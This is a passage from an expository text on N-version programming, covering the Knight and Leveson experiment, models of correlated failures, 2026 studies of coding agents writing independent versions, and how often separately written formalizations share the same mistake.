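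Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed 9,656 times, or on just under 1% of inputs, and the average was about 702 failures per million. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more versions failed together:

| Versions failing on the same input | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

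Some coincident failures will happen by chance, so the question is how many to expect. Let p₁ be the share of inputs on which version 1 fails, p₂ the share for version 2, and so on. If the versions fail independently, the probability that none of them fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

The probability that exactly one fails, P₁, is the sum over all versions of the probability that this version fails and the other 26 don't. Whatever is left is the probability of a coincident failure:

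P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Multiplying P by the number of inputs, n, gives the expected count. Knight and Leveson don't print it, but their table of failures gives about 127, which is also the figure in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The observed count, K = 1,255, is about ten times as high. To measure how surprising that is, they calculated how many standard deviations separate the two:

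z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

The result was 100.51. A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The overlap between single pairs of programs can be even more striking. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all 323 inputs that version 8, from Virginia, failed on. Version 20 failed on only 936 of the million inputs, so if the two had failed independently, they would be expected to share about 0.3 failures. All the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved versions from both universities, which suggests that the faults did not come from bad habits taught at one university.

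### What the programmers got wrong

Knight and Leveson's team found 45 faults in the 27 programs. Some were slips that only one programmer made. In one version, the programmer typed y[i] where y[j] belonged, which caused 1,297 failures. In another, a function had no return value on one of its paths, so it returned whatever was in memory.

The faults that several programmers shared were more mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. This would be correct in exact arithmetic, but the comparison function had limited precision. Near 0° and 180°, the cosine barely changes with the angle, so two different angles could count as equal. Other programmers had to check whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0° or 180°, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases.

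Programs with the same fault didn't always fail on the same inputs, because the rest of each program affected when the fault showed. The four versions with the cosine mistake each failed between 71 and 206 times because of it, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. One version with the straight-line mistake, however, failed on 231 inputs, and another failed on 37, all of them among the 231.

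About half of the faults involved two or more programs. One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of the problem are harder than others. The students' questionnaires support this, since they gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts were most difficult. Another explanation is that compilers and ordinary testing catch individual slips more easily than misconceptions, so the remaining faults are disproportionately shared. If the second explanation is right, a formalization that has already passed some basic tests is more likely to share its remaining errors with other formalizations. Knight and Leveson didn't think their specification caused the common faults, because those faults didn't involve anything ambiguous or missing in it.

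*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the failures in more detail. Some programmers had made equivalent logical errors, while others had made apparently different errors that still caused failures on the same inputs. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that some special cases cause difficulty in several parts of a solution, so programmers can go wrong at different steps. They also concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would probably not have prevented many of these shared failures.

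This second finding matters for formalizations because there are only two possible verdicts, so two formalizations that are wrong on the same case always agree on it. For the list question, both might accept −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the agreement would look the same whether the formalizers had made the same mistake or different ones. If the mistakes are different, there may be another case on which only one formalization is wrong, and testing that case would distinguish them.

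### The dispute over the result

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and Lyu argued that the 1986 experiment had tested casual programming rather than N-version programming done properly. The specification was only six pages long, each student worked alone on a class project, and nobody had imposed a development method. In their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), pairs of programmers, paid full-time, spent twelve weeks writing flight-control software in six languages from a 64-page specification. They removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only two of those were identical to each other. Joseph added that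 an acceptance test of 200 cases was far too small for software on which lives depend.

Knight and Leveson replied that their programs were better than those in the UCLA experiments that had published failure rates. Their programs averaged 0.0007 failures per input, against 0.27 in one of Kelly's experiments, although they conceded that Kelly may have chosen difficult inputs on purpose. They also argued that the 64-page specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. They added that counting identical faults couldn't show that failures were independent, because different faults can cause failures on the same input. The UCLA group hadn't published the failure data needed to test for independence.

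The best evidence for Knight and Leveson's position came from a NASA-led project in which four universities produced 20 programs by a method close to the one at UCLA. The researchers, including Kelly, ran the same kind of test and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson cite another experiment, by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing of eight versions was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. This makes sense if test designers overlook the same cases as programmers.

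Their answer to the objection about using student programmers is weaker. They point out that every experiment in the dispute used students. In their own experiment, a program by a student with more than ten years of professional experience had failures that correlated with those of a program by a student with none. This single case shows that experience doesn't guarantee different mistakes, but not how often professionals would make the same ones.

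Joseph also objected to Knight and Leveson's definition of failure. If two of three versions are wrong but give different answers, no majority exists, so the system produces no wrong result. They responded that a system which produces no result when it needs one has failed. That is a good answer for an aircraft, but in a cross-check two different wrong answers still reveal a problem. The 1,255 coincident failures are therefore an upper limit on the number of inputs where a comparison could have missed an error. The actual number may be close to this limit, because the results didn't change when the researchers repeated the vote separately for each output.

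Bishop's *Review of Software Design Diversity* (1995) describes how programs can fail together even when their underlying mistakes are independent, through what it calls error masking. Suppose an output is true whenever at least one of several conditions is true. If a program gets one condition wrong, the error shows only when all the other conditions are false. Programs with mistakes in different conditions can therefore fail on the same inputs.

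Suppose two programs make independent internal mistakes on shares a and b of the inputs, and all the other conditions are false on a share s. The programs then visibly fail on shares a·s and b·s. They fail together on a·b·s, because the same inputs expose both programs' mistakes. If the visible failures were independent, the programs would fail together on only (a·s)(b·s) = a·b·s². Joint failures are therefore 1/s times as common as independence would predict, or ten times as common if s is one in ten.

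The launch problem contains many such combinations. Bishop estimates that masking could raise coincident failures by a factor of ten to a hundred, and suggests the problem may be close to a worst case. Masking could account for much of the tenfold excess in 1986, but it can't explain all of it, because the programmers did make equivalent logical errors. The NASA programs, which calculated an aircraft's acceleration from its sensors, left little room for masking, yet they still contained many near-identical faults and failed together.

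### Coding agents repeat the experiment

Forty years later, AI systems had made it practical to repeat the experiment with more versions. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to coding agents, which are language models combined with software that lets them write files, run code and revise their work. They used 23 models in five such systems: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each model wrote the program once in Pascal, once in Python and once in Rust, for a total of 69 configurations. Like the students, the agents received fifteen sample inputs and the function for comparing real numbers.

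Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed a 200-case acceptance test. Twelve of the others never produced the required file, five crashed immediately and four gave a wrong output. Ron and colleagues then ran the 48 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of their own reference program. Twenty-seven never failed, a much larger share than among the students' versions, and the worst failed 10,469 times.

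At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, whereas independence predicts 115.36. The excess is 29.20 standard deviations, so Ron and colleagues rejected independence too. The observed count is only 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times in 1986, but this doesn't mean that the agents were more independent than the students. The version with 10,469 failures would often coincide with others by chance, and it alone accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within single languages, the excess was much larger:

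| Versions | Number | Expected coincident failures | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All languages | 48 | 115.36 | 429 |
| Python | 18 | 23.97 | 419 |
| Rust | 17 | 4.91 | 419 |
| Pascal | 13 | 2.70 | 419 |

The number 419 recurs because many of the programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Twenty-one versions failed at least once, and Ron and colleagues report 121 pairs among them with identical failures. That is possible only if sixteen versions share one set of failures and two others share another. Based on the published counts, the sixteen appear to have all failed on the same 419 inputs. Of the 121 pairs, 81 were of programs in two different languages, and 87 were of programs from two different agent systems.

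The failures were concentrated in two of the conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The most common mistake, made in many versions, was to calculate the circumcircle, which passes through all three points, instead of the smallest circle that encloses them. The two circles are the same when the points form a triangle with no angle above 90°, but otherwise the circumcircle is too large.

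A circle of radius 2 around (2, 0) encloses the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), but their circumcircle has a radius of 2.5. If the given radius is 2.2, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't. If the given radius is 3, both methods return the right answer. The mistake therefore shows only when the given radius lies between the radii of the two circles, which helps explain why 200 random tests missed it.

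Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a smaller group of faults, in which the text didn't say which side to measure an angle from. The two choices are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not under the limited-precision comparison, much like the students' angles and cosines. The explanation fits the circle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has only one meaning. The agents got the geometry wrong, though clearer wording might have helped them.

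None of the eleven admitted versions from OpenAI Codex failed, so the choice of system mattered. But using different systems and languages didn't guarantee different mistakes. Two programs picked from the group of sixteen, perhaps one in Rust from one company and one in Python from another, would probably have given the same outputs on a million inputs.

The experiment used a single specification, and each configuration produced one program, so another run would give different counts. Ron and colleagues list overlapping training data as one possible reason for shared mistakes, but with only one specification they couldn't separate its effect from that of the problem's difficulty.

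### Twelve models on 224 problems

A month later, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader study. It used 224 problems from programming contests, leaving out those that almost every program or almost none had solved. Twelve models wrote solutions in five languages from three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step and a request for an unconventional solution. Each combination of model, language and prompt produced five programs per problem. The researchers discarded the roughly 41% of programs that failed one of three basic tests, as an acceptance test would have done.

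The measure of overlap compares two programs at a time. If one fails Fᵢ of T tests and the other fails Fⱼ, they would share FᵢFⱼ/T failures on average by chance. For example, two programs that each fail two of ten tests would share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, their overlap is 3.0 standard deviations above that average.

On ordinary inputs, the average overlap in failures between pairs of faulty programs was 2.04 standard deviations above chance, and about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the average rose to 3.39. Programs by the same model overlapped more than programs by different models, while changing the prompt made almost no difference. The overlap between different models was 0.80 for GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but 2.40 for Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, two of the weaker models. The chance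 baseline treats all tests as equally difficult, so some of this overlap reflects tests that were hard for every model. Separating ordinary inputs from edge cases removes only part of that effect.

Nogueira and colleagues then simulated votes among three or five programs. They counted a program or a group as reliable on a problem if it passed every test. To isolate the effect of shared failures, they calculated how much the vote would have gained if the programs had failed independently, and divided the actual gain by that figure:

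share of gain realized = actual gain / gain under independence

A value of 1 would mean that voting worked as well as independence promises, and 0 that it didn't help at all.

| Group | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| At least two models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |

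Average reliability rose from 0.88 for a single program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five. Choosing different models helped most, but it achieved less than half of the possible gain. The best pairing on this measure, GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash, reached 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five, but the measure shows how well models complement each other, not how good the result is. The most reliable pair scored 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS alone. When one model is much better than the rest, the others can outvote it even if it is right.

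The researchers also read roughly 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems to see whether different failures had different causes. Often they didn't. For one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault because they considered overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignored where the values were. Brilliant and colleagues had found the reverse in 1990, when different logical errors led to the same failures. A cross-check is harmed less when one misunderstanding leads to different failures, because a comparison can still reveal that the programs differ.

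Other shared faults have no counterpart in formalization. In one problem, many programs used a slow method and ran out of time on the same large inputs. In another, they reserved too much memory and crashed. A formula doesn't run, so these faults probably make the figures worse than they would be for formalizations. But contest problems are short and precise, with a single correct behaviour. Nogueira and colleagues regard them as a best case for independence, since vague requirements would allow more shared misunderstandings. They didn't test the largest models, and several of the twelve they tested were already old by July 2026. The stronger models' failures tended to overlap less with those of other models, but programs from a single strong model still failed together.

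### What redundancy gains without independence

None of the tests described above supported independence, but voting reduced failures on average wherever researchers measured its effect. We can use the counts from the two launch-interceptor experiments to estimate how much voting helped and how much shared mistakes reduced that benefit. The table gives average failures per million inputs, mostly calculated from the published counts.

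| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A single version fails | 702 | 387 |
| At least two of three fail | 37 | 131 |
| The same, if independent | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both of two fail | 13 | at least 44 |
| The same, if independent | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Voting among three students' programs cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19, but would have cut it by a factor of more than 600 if the programs had failed independently. For the agents' programs, the mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for single versions to 130.99 for triples, a factor of only about three. The two experiments used different random inputs, so the absolute rates aren't strictly comparable. Still, the agents' programs failed less often than the students' individually. They failed more often in triples because so many of them had the circle mistake.

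The agents' averages also depend heavily on one bad program. Without the version that failed 10,469 times, a single version would fail about 173 times on average, not far above the average of 131 for triples. Much of the benefit of voting came from outvoting that program. No triple failed more than 419 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible triples, or 68%, never failed, compared with 56% of single versions. Ron and colleagues consider this enough to make N-version programming with agents useful, and it probably is for a user who can't tell in advance which program is bad.

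The rows for two versions are closer to a cross-check, where people compare two results and stop if they differ. Knight and Leveson mention two real systems that work this way. When the outputs differed, the Airbus A310's slat and flap control disconnected, and a Swedish railway system turned the signals red. A wrong result can pass such a comparison only if both versions fail. Among the students' programs, both versions failed on 13 inputs in a million, compared with 702 for a single version, so a comparison would have caught at least 98% of the failures. For the agents' programs, the same calculation gives at most about 89%.

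Voting also reduced failures in later experiments with human programmers. Bishop reports that in an experiment by the University of Iowa and the company Rockwell, which used stricter development and testing, three versions voting together were on average about 13 times as reliable as a single version. For the NASA programs he gives a factor of only four. The table in Knight and Leveson's reply implies a factor of 30 for the same programs, but Bishop's figure is probably safer because it comes from a statistically unbiased estimate.

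Individual combinations vary widely around these averages. Depending on the operating mode, between 60% and 80% of the NASA triples masked every failure, while about one in ten reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less, mostly because their members had similar faults. Someone who commissions only three versions can't tell from their agreement which kind of triple they have.

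## Why do separate authors make the same mistake, and what does it cost?

Two authors who work separately can still make mistakes on the same questions, because some questions are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) turned this into a short calculation at NASA in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a year before Knight and Leveson published their experiment. The calculation shows how much more often two authors err together than they would if their errors were independent. With one more quantity, it also gives the chance that two formalizations are wrong when they agree.

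### Why hard cases make errors coincide

Let x be a case, meaning one input to a program or one whole question to be formalized. Let θ(x) be the share of possible authors who would get x wrong, which is also the probability that an author picked at random gets it wrong. Let E[…] be the average over cases, weighted by how often each case occurs. The average error rate is then p = E[θ].

Now pick two authors at random and keep them apart. On any one case, neither author's result affects the other's, so both err with probability θ(x) · θ(x). Averaging over the cases gives

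P(both err) = E[θ²]

The variance of θ measures how much difficulty differs from case to case. By definition it equals E[θ²] − p², so

P(both err) = p² + Var(θ)

If errors were independent, the probability that two authors both get a case wrong would be p², where p is the average probability of error. The actual probability is p² plus the variance in the probability of error across cases, which is positive unless all cases are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, authors err together more often than independence predicts, even if they work separately.

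Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, under another with probability 0.6, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the coins were independent, both would land tails in 25% of throws. The true figure is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 26%, because the first coin's result is evidence about which condition holds, and therefore about the second coin. In the same way, one author's error is evidence that the case is hard, which raises the probability that the second author errs from p to p + Var(θ)/p.

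The excess in the coin example is tiny because the two conditions are so similar. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with a large excess. Every program is correct on the same 99% of inputs, and on the remaining 1% between 10% and 70% of programs fail, depending on the input. A single program fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two programs both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the 0.0034% that independence predicts. If the first program fails on an input, the second has a 64% chance of failing on it too.

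Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder pattern, in which no more than one programmer in ten gets any given input wrong and the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. A designer who assumed that versions fail independently would commission five to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but would need seventeen. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent the pattern because nobody had data on how difficulty varies across inputs. Still, it shows that good authors don't necessarily fail independently, and that how far they depart from independence depends on how unevenly their errors are spread over the cases.

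The wording of the task is one source of uneven difficulty. Bishop describes an experiment with three versions of a reactor shutdown program. Only 12 of the 104 faults found came from the specification, but these accounted for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed nearly all the ordinary slips but only 2 of the 12 faults that every programmer was prone to make because they shared a specification. In another experiment, experienced teams in England, Norway and Finland wrote a similar program, and all the faults found by comparing the programs came from gaps and ambiguities in the requirements. Two faults occurred in two versions each, but the other five occurred in only one, because the teams had read the same passage differently. An unclear question therefore makes errors more likely, but separate authors may make different ones.

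### Using two different methods

If both authors find the same cases hard, one remedy is to choose authors who don't. Littlewood and Miller extended the model in this direction in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). Suppose one author uses method A and the other method B, with their own difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B and average error rates p_A and p_B. On a given case both err with probability θ_A(x) · θ_B(x), and averaging gives

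P(both err) = p_A · p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance replaces the variance. It is positive if cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative, two different methods could in principle fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

A small invented example shows how. There are two equally common kinds of question, and each method has trouble with a different kind.

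| | First kind | Second kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author using A errs | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Author using B errs | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Two authors using A both err | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| One using A and one using B both err | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If the authors made mistakes independently, the figure would be 4%. The mixed pair does better than that and the matched pair does worse, even though all the authors are equally good on average.

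This is the argument for forced diversity, deliberately giving authors different languages, methods or materials. It holds even if the covariance isn't negative, because (θ_A − θ_B)² can't be less than zero, so θ_A · θ_B is at most the average of θ_A² and θ_B². A mixed pair therefore errs together no more often than the average of an AA pair and a BB pair. If those two matched pairs err together equally often, a mixed pair does so no more often than either.

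Using two different methods can make shared failures more likely if one method is worse than the other. Suppose authors using method A err on 5% of questions of every kind, and authors using method B err on 40%. Two authors using A would both err on 0.25% of questions, while a mixed pair would both err on 2%. Littlewood and colleagues point out that a manager would need to know how good each method is and where it fails, and that this knowledge is usually missing. People may know which mistakes a method encourages, but they seldom know how often those mistakes will matter in use.

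Evidence of negative covariance is thin. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. Bishop reports some natural examples from the reactor experiment with the three national teams. When a certain binary function in one program failed, it always produced a 1, while its counterpart in the other program always produced a 0, so the two could never be wrong at once.

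Using different programming languages may be a weak way to force diversity. Across the experiments that Bishop reviewed, the choice of language had little to do with how many faults the versions shared. Similarly, the coding agents of 2026 made the same circle mistake in Pascal, Python and Rust. The language affects how an author writes the answer down, which happens after any misunderstanding of the geometry.

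Formalizers' methods can also differ too much. Dai and colleagues describe an attempt to separate a language model's errors on the list question by building two small formal languages from different halves of its earlier attempts. The model wrote seven correct formalizations in one language and none in the other, so there was no correct pair that could agree. But a wrong formalization appeared in both languages and would have passed the cross-check. Dai and colleagues designed their own method to avoid this by requiring that both languages can express the right answer.

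### Voting needs more than comparison does

Eckhardt and Lee, like Knight and Leveson later, counted a failure even if the system detected it. They had in mind systems such as flight controls, which have to vote, so most of the versions must be right. A cross-check only requires that the versions differ whenever one of them is wrong.

On a case with error rate θ, at least two of three authors err with probability 3θ² − 2θ³, and both of two authors err with probability θ². The first probability is 3 − 2θ times the second, so it is larger for every θ between 0 and 1, and nearly three times as large when errors are rare. Bishop makes the same comparison between a voting triple and a pair that shuts the system down when its outputs differ. If 90% of versions are free of faults, and all faulty ones fail alike, the triple is unsafe 2.8% of the time and the pair 1%. The pair's drawback is interruptions,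 since 18% of pairs contain exactly one faulty version.

Adding voters makes a majority vote less reliable on hard cases, where more than half of all authors are wrong. With an error rate of 60%, a majority vote among three authors is wrong 65% of the time, and among five, 68%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the overall failure rate is lowest with seven versions and rises with more. The chance that every version is wrong keeps falling as versions are added, whatever the error rate, so requiring all versions to agree lets through fewer wrong results.

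Forced diversity is also safer with comparison than with voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that when a system fails only if all its versions fail, the best design spreads the versions evenly across several equally good methods. With three methods and five versions, for instance, AABBC is better than AAABC. The rule does not hold for majority voting among three versions, and they mention cases in which mixing methods does worse than using one method for all three.

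Testing experiments give some practical support. In a repeat of the reactor experiment, researchers examined all three programs whenever any of their outputs differed, and found 31 of 33 faults. Two other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote exposed it, and found 18 of 27 and 123 of 270. Bishop thinks the difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. When two programs share a fault, they outvote the correct one, which is then treated as faulty, but a person who examines every difference has a chance to notice the error. The programs also differed between experiments, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

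What a comparison needs, in Bishop's phrase, is "just dissimilarity", even between two wrong formalizations.

### How often is an agreed formalization wrong?

The answer therefore depends on the chance that both formalizers err and on the error coincidence, m, the share of wrong pairs whose members are equivalent to each other.

Kim, Vouk and McAllister assume in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting* that there are r possible outputs, one of them correct, and that a program that fails is equally likely to produce any of the other r − 1. Two failing programs then match with probability 1/(r − 1), so m is 1 with two possible outputs and 0.5 with three. A question has endless wrong formalizations, so the same assumption would put m near zero. But authors are more likely to make some mistakes than others. Forgetting when −1 is allowed is an easy way to get the list question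 wrong, and most of the other ways are too strange for anyone to write.

Two formalizations of the same question can agree in two ways. Both may be correct, which happens with probability (1 − θ)², and then they are equivalent because they admit exactly the same cases. Or both may be wrong in the same way, which happens with probability mθ². A correct formalization is never equivalent to a wrong one. Averaging over questions gives

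P(wrong | two agree) = mE[θ²] / (mE[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²])

Consider an illustrative set of questions, with numbers chosen for clarity and not taken from any experiment. On 90% of the questions the error rate is 0.05, on the other 10% it is 0.80, and m is 0.5 throughout. Then

p = 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.125

E[θ²] = 0.9 × 0.0025 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.06625

E[(1 − θ)²] = 0.9 × 0.9025 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.81625

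P(wrong | two agree) = 0.033125 / (0.033125 + 0.81625) = 3.9%

Under independence, p² replaces E[θ²] and (1 − p)² replaces E[(1 − θ)²], which gives an error rate of 1.0%. The cross-check is useful because it cuts the error rate from 12.5% to 3.9% among the questions it accepts, but someone who assumed independence would underestimate the remaining error rate by a factor of about four.

For a thousand such questions, the expected results are as follows.

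| | 900 easy questions | 100 hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 812 | 4 |
| One correct, one wrong | 86 | 32 |
| Both wrong, in different ways | 1 | 32 |
| Both wrong, in the same way | 1 | 32 |

The two formalizers agree on 813 easy questions, and only about one of those agreements is wrong. They also agree on 36 hard questions, but 32 of those agreements (89%) are wrong, so almost all the wrong formalizations that pass the comparison come from the hard tenth of the questions. The formalizers disagree on 64 of the 100 hard questions and about one in ten of the easy ones, which makes disagreement a fair sign of a hard question. But agreement doesn't show whether the question was easy or both formalizers made the same mistake.

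A third formalizer helps on average. If a third wrong formalization has a 0.5 probability of matching two wrong ones that already agree, the error rate among agreeing triples falls to about 1.6%.

| | All questions | All questions, if errors were independent | Hard questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One formalization is wrong | 12.5% | 12.5% | 80% |
| An agreeing pair is wrong | 3.9% | 1.0% | 89% |
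| An agreeing triple is wrong | 1.6% | 0.07% | 94% |

In the last column the figures rise. The reason is easiest to see in odds. On a question with error rate θ, the odds that one formalization is wrong are θ to 1 − θ. Each further formalization that agrees multiplies those odds by

mθ / (1 − θ)

On the easy questions this factor is about 0.026, so one agreement divides the odds of an error by about 38. On the hard questions it is 2, so each agreement doubles the odds that the shared answer is wrong. The factor passes 1 when θ is greater than 1/(1 + m), which is two thirds if m is 0.5, and agreement is then evidence against the formalization. Agreement is therefore the weakest evidence on the questions where people most need a check. The triple's overall figure improves only because so few hard questions produce three matching answers.

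The 0.5 for the third match is also optimistic. It would be right if there were exactly two wrong formalizations, both equally common. Suppose 70% of wrong formalizations contain the same mistake and the rest are all different. Two wrong ones then match with almost the same probability as before, 0.49, but once two have matched, a third wrong one matches them with probability 0.7. The triple's error rate becomes 2.2%, so adding formalizers helps less when one mistake is much more common than the others.

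The list question is a real example of a mistake that was more common than the correct answer. Dai and colleagues collected thirty attempts from a language model, of which eight gave the permissive formula and five the correct one. This means 28 pairs of attempts agree on the permissive formula and only 10 on the correct one, so an agreeing pair is wrong at least 74% of the time. Plurality voting over all thirty also picks the permissive formula.

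*FCP* (2026) describes a system that checks AI-written programs against requirements that formalizers write in isolation. In one task, a gift card had a limit of $500 and a $5 bonus for loading $100 or more. The program had to reject a load that would take the card over the limit, but the text didn't say whether the bonus counted. A load of $495.01 is under the limit by itself and one cent over with the bonus. On the literal reading, which served as the reference, the program must accept it. Both formalizers and all three models that wrote programs counted the bonus, so the system certified three programs that violated the reference reading. These were the system's only false certificates in the experiments with code.

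As a remedy, the researchers forced diversity by telling a further formalizer to use the reading of the ambiguous phrase that nobody had chosen. Any requirement that came out differently went back to the task's author. Across ten tasks, this removed the three false certificates but also held back 12 of 87 true ones. The researchers had designed the step after seeing the failure, so its success on that failure was to be expected. The step also depends on somebody noticing which phrase is ambiguous, and an earlier stage of the system had flagged the phrase in only one of the two requirements it affected.

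### What someone would have to measure

Using the formula on a real project requires E[θ²] and m for that project's questions and formalizers. Littlewood and colleagues considered θ(x) practically impossible to estimate, because doing so would take many separate programs for the same task. Language models have removed part of this obstacle, since running one thirty times on a question is inexpensive. Two fresh runs of one model satisfy the no-contact assumption almost perfectly, but they can still share most of their mistakes because they have the same θ on every question.

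The remaining obstacle is finding out which formalizations are wrong, which can't be done from the agreement rate alone. In the worked example, the two formalizers agree on 85% of questions, and 3.9% of those agreements are wrong. If every question had an error rate of 0.08, they would still agree on 85%, but only 0.4% of the agreements would be wrong. Somebody therefore has to check a sample of the formalizations against the intended meaning.

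E[θ²] and m can be estimated from a sample of questions like those in the project, without estimating θ for each question. Experts judge two formalizations of each sampled question. The share of questions on which both are wrong is an estimate of E[θ²], and the share of those wrong pairs in which the two formalizations are equivalent is an estimate of m. To estimate only the error rate among agreeing pairs, the experts can judge just those pairs. With a thousand questions like those in the example, about 849 pairs would agree and 33 of those would be wrong, which would put the error rate between roughly 2.6% and 5.2% with 95% confidence. Only 36 of the agreeing pairs would come from hard questions, so an estimate for those questions alone would be much rougher.

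Whether such figures carry over depends on several assumptions. The first is that the formalizers work independently. The executable tests in *AuXSpec* violated this assumption and repeated the errors of the specifications they accompanied. Reviewers found no test that accepted different outputs than its specification did, so m in the formula was 1. Formalizations can also lose independence indirectly, when people correct them all with the same examples. Each one improves, but the errors that survive are the ones those examples miss. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* studies this trade-off for programs, where debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse.

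The formula also assumes that both formalizers come from one population. For two different models, mθ² becomes mθ_Aθ_B and (1 − θ)² becomes (1 − θ_A)(1 − θ_B), and m has to be measured on pairs with one formalization from each model. Nogueira and colleagues argue that any measurement of independence in generated code must separate the effects of model, language and prompt. By the same reasoning, a figure measured on one model shouldn't be used for a pair of different models.

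If m varies from question to question, the overall formula still holds, provided that m is calculated from all the wrong pairs together, but the breakdown into easy and hard questions changes. If hard questions tend to have one tempting misreading, as the gift card did, m is higher for them. In the example, raising m to 0.9 on the hard questions and lowering it to 0.1 on the easy ones increases the error rate of agreeing pairs from 3.9% to 6.6%. A value of m measured on easy practice questions would then be far too low, making agreement look more reliable than it is.

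An equivalence check can miss many equivalences without making the accepted formalizations less reliable. If it misses half of all equivalences, and misses them equally often for right and wrong pairs, both terms in the formula shrink by half and the result stays the same. Coverage falls, because the check accepts fewer questions. But if matching wrong answers are simpler than matching correct ones, and so easier to prove equivalent, a larger share of the accepted formalizations will be wrong.

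All of these figures are averages over many questions and many possible authors. Littlewood and colleagues stress that such averages can guide a choice between methods but don't establish how reliable a particular pair of programs is. Similarly, someone with two matching formalizations of a question knows at best the average error rate. The true rate for that question could be near zero or, as with the hard questions in the example, close to 90%.

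## What happens when people formalize the same text separately?

We can only estimate how often two formalizers share a mistake by studying people who work on real texts. Several engineering projects in the 1980s kept the necessary records. They produced programs rather than formulas, but some of the teams wrote a formal specification first. In one project, every fault found in the final comparison came from the requirements or a specification. A later experiment asked 52 programmers to turn a speed limit into software.

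### A reactor shutdown program, written three times

The reactor experiment with teams in England, Norway and Finland was called the Project on Diverse Software (PODS). The program had to shut down a reactor if its power rose too high. In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) list the project's main aims as finding out whether separately written versions are worth having, evaluating a formal specification language called X-SPEX, and comparing high-level with low-level programming languages.

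*Software Fault Tolerance* (Simcox, 1988), a memorandum for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, describes how the participants divided the work. A British safety directorate acted as the customer and wrote the requirements. The English team worked from them informally, while the Norwegian and Finnish teams first translated them into X-SPEX. The English and Finnish teams then programmed in Fortran, and the Norwegian team in assembly language, which specifies individual processor instructions. One version took nearly 1,000 hours, and all three together took nearly 2,300.

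After all three programs had passed the same acceptance tests, the researchers ran them on about 600,000 test cases and investigated every disagreement. They corrected the faulty program, repeated the acceptance tests and resumed the comparison. This exposed seven faults. They report only two programming mistakes, both of which the teams introduced while making corrections.

The two accounts differ slightly on what caused the seven faults. Bishop attributes all of them to omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Simcox attributes six to the customer's text, which he calls ambiguous or incorrect, and one to the formal specification. If he is right, translating the requirements into X-SPEX introduced a mistake. Bishop took part in the project and Simcox was summarizing other people's work, but a single fault can easily have both causes, since an unclear sentence makes a wrong translation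 more likely.

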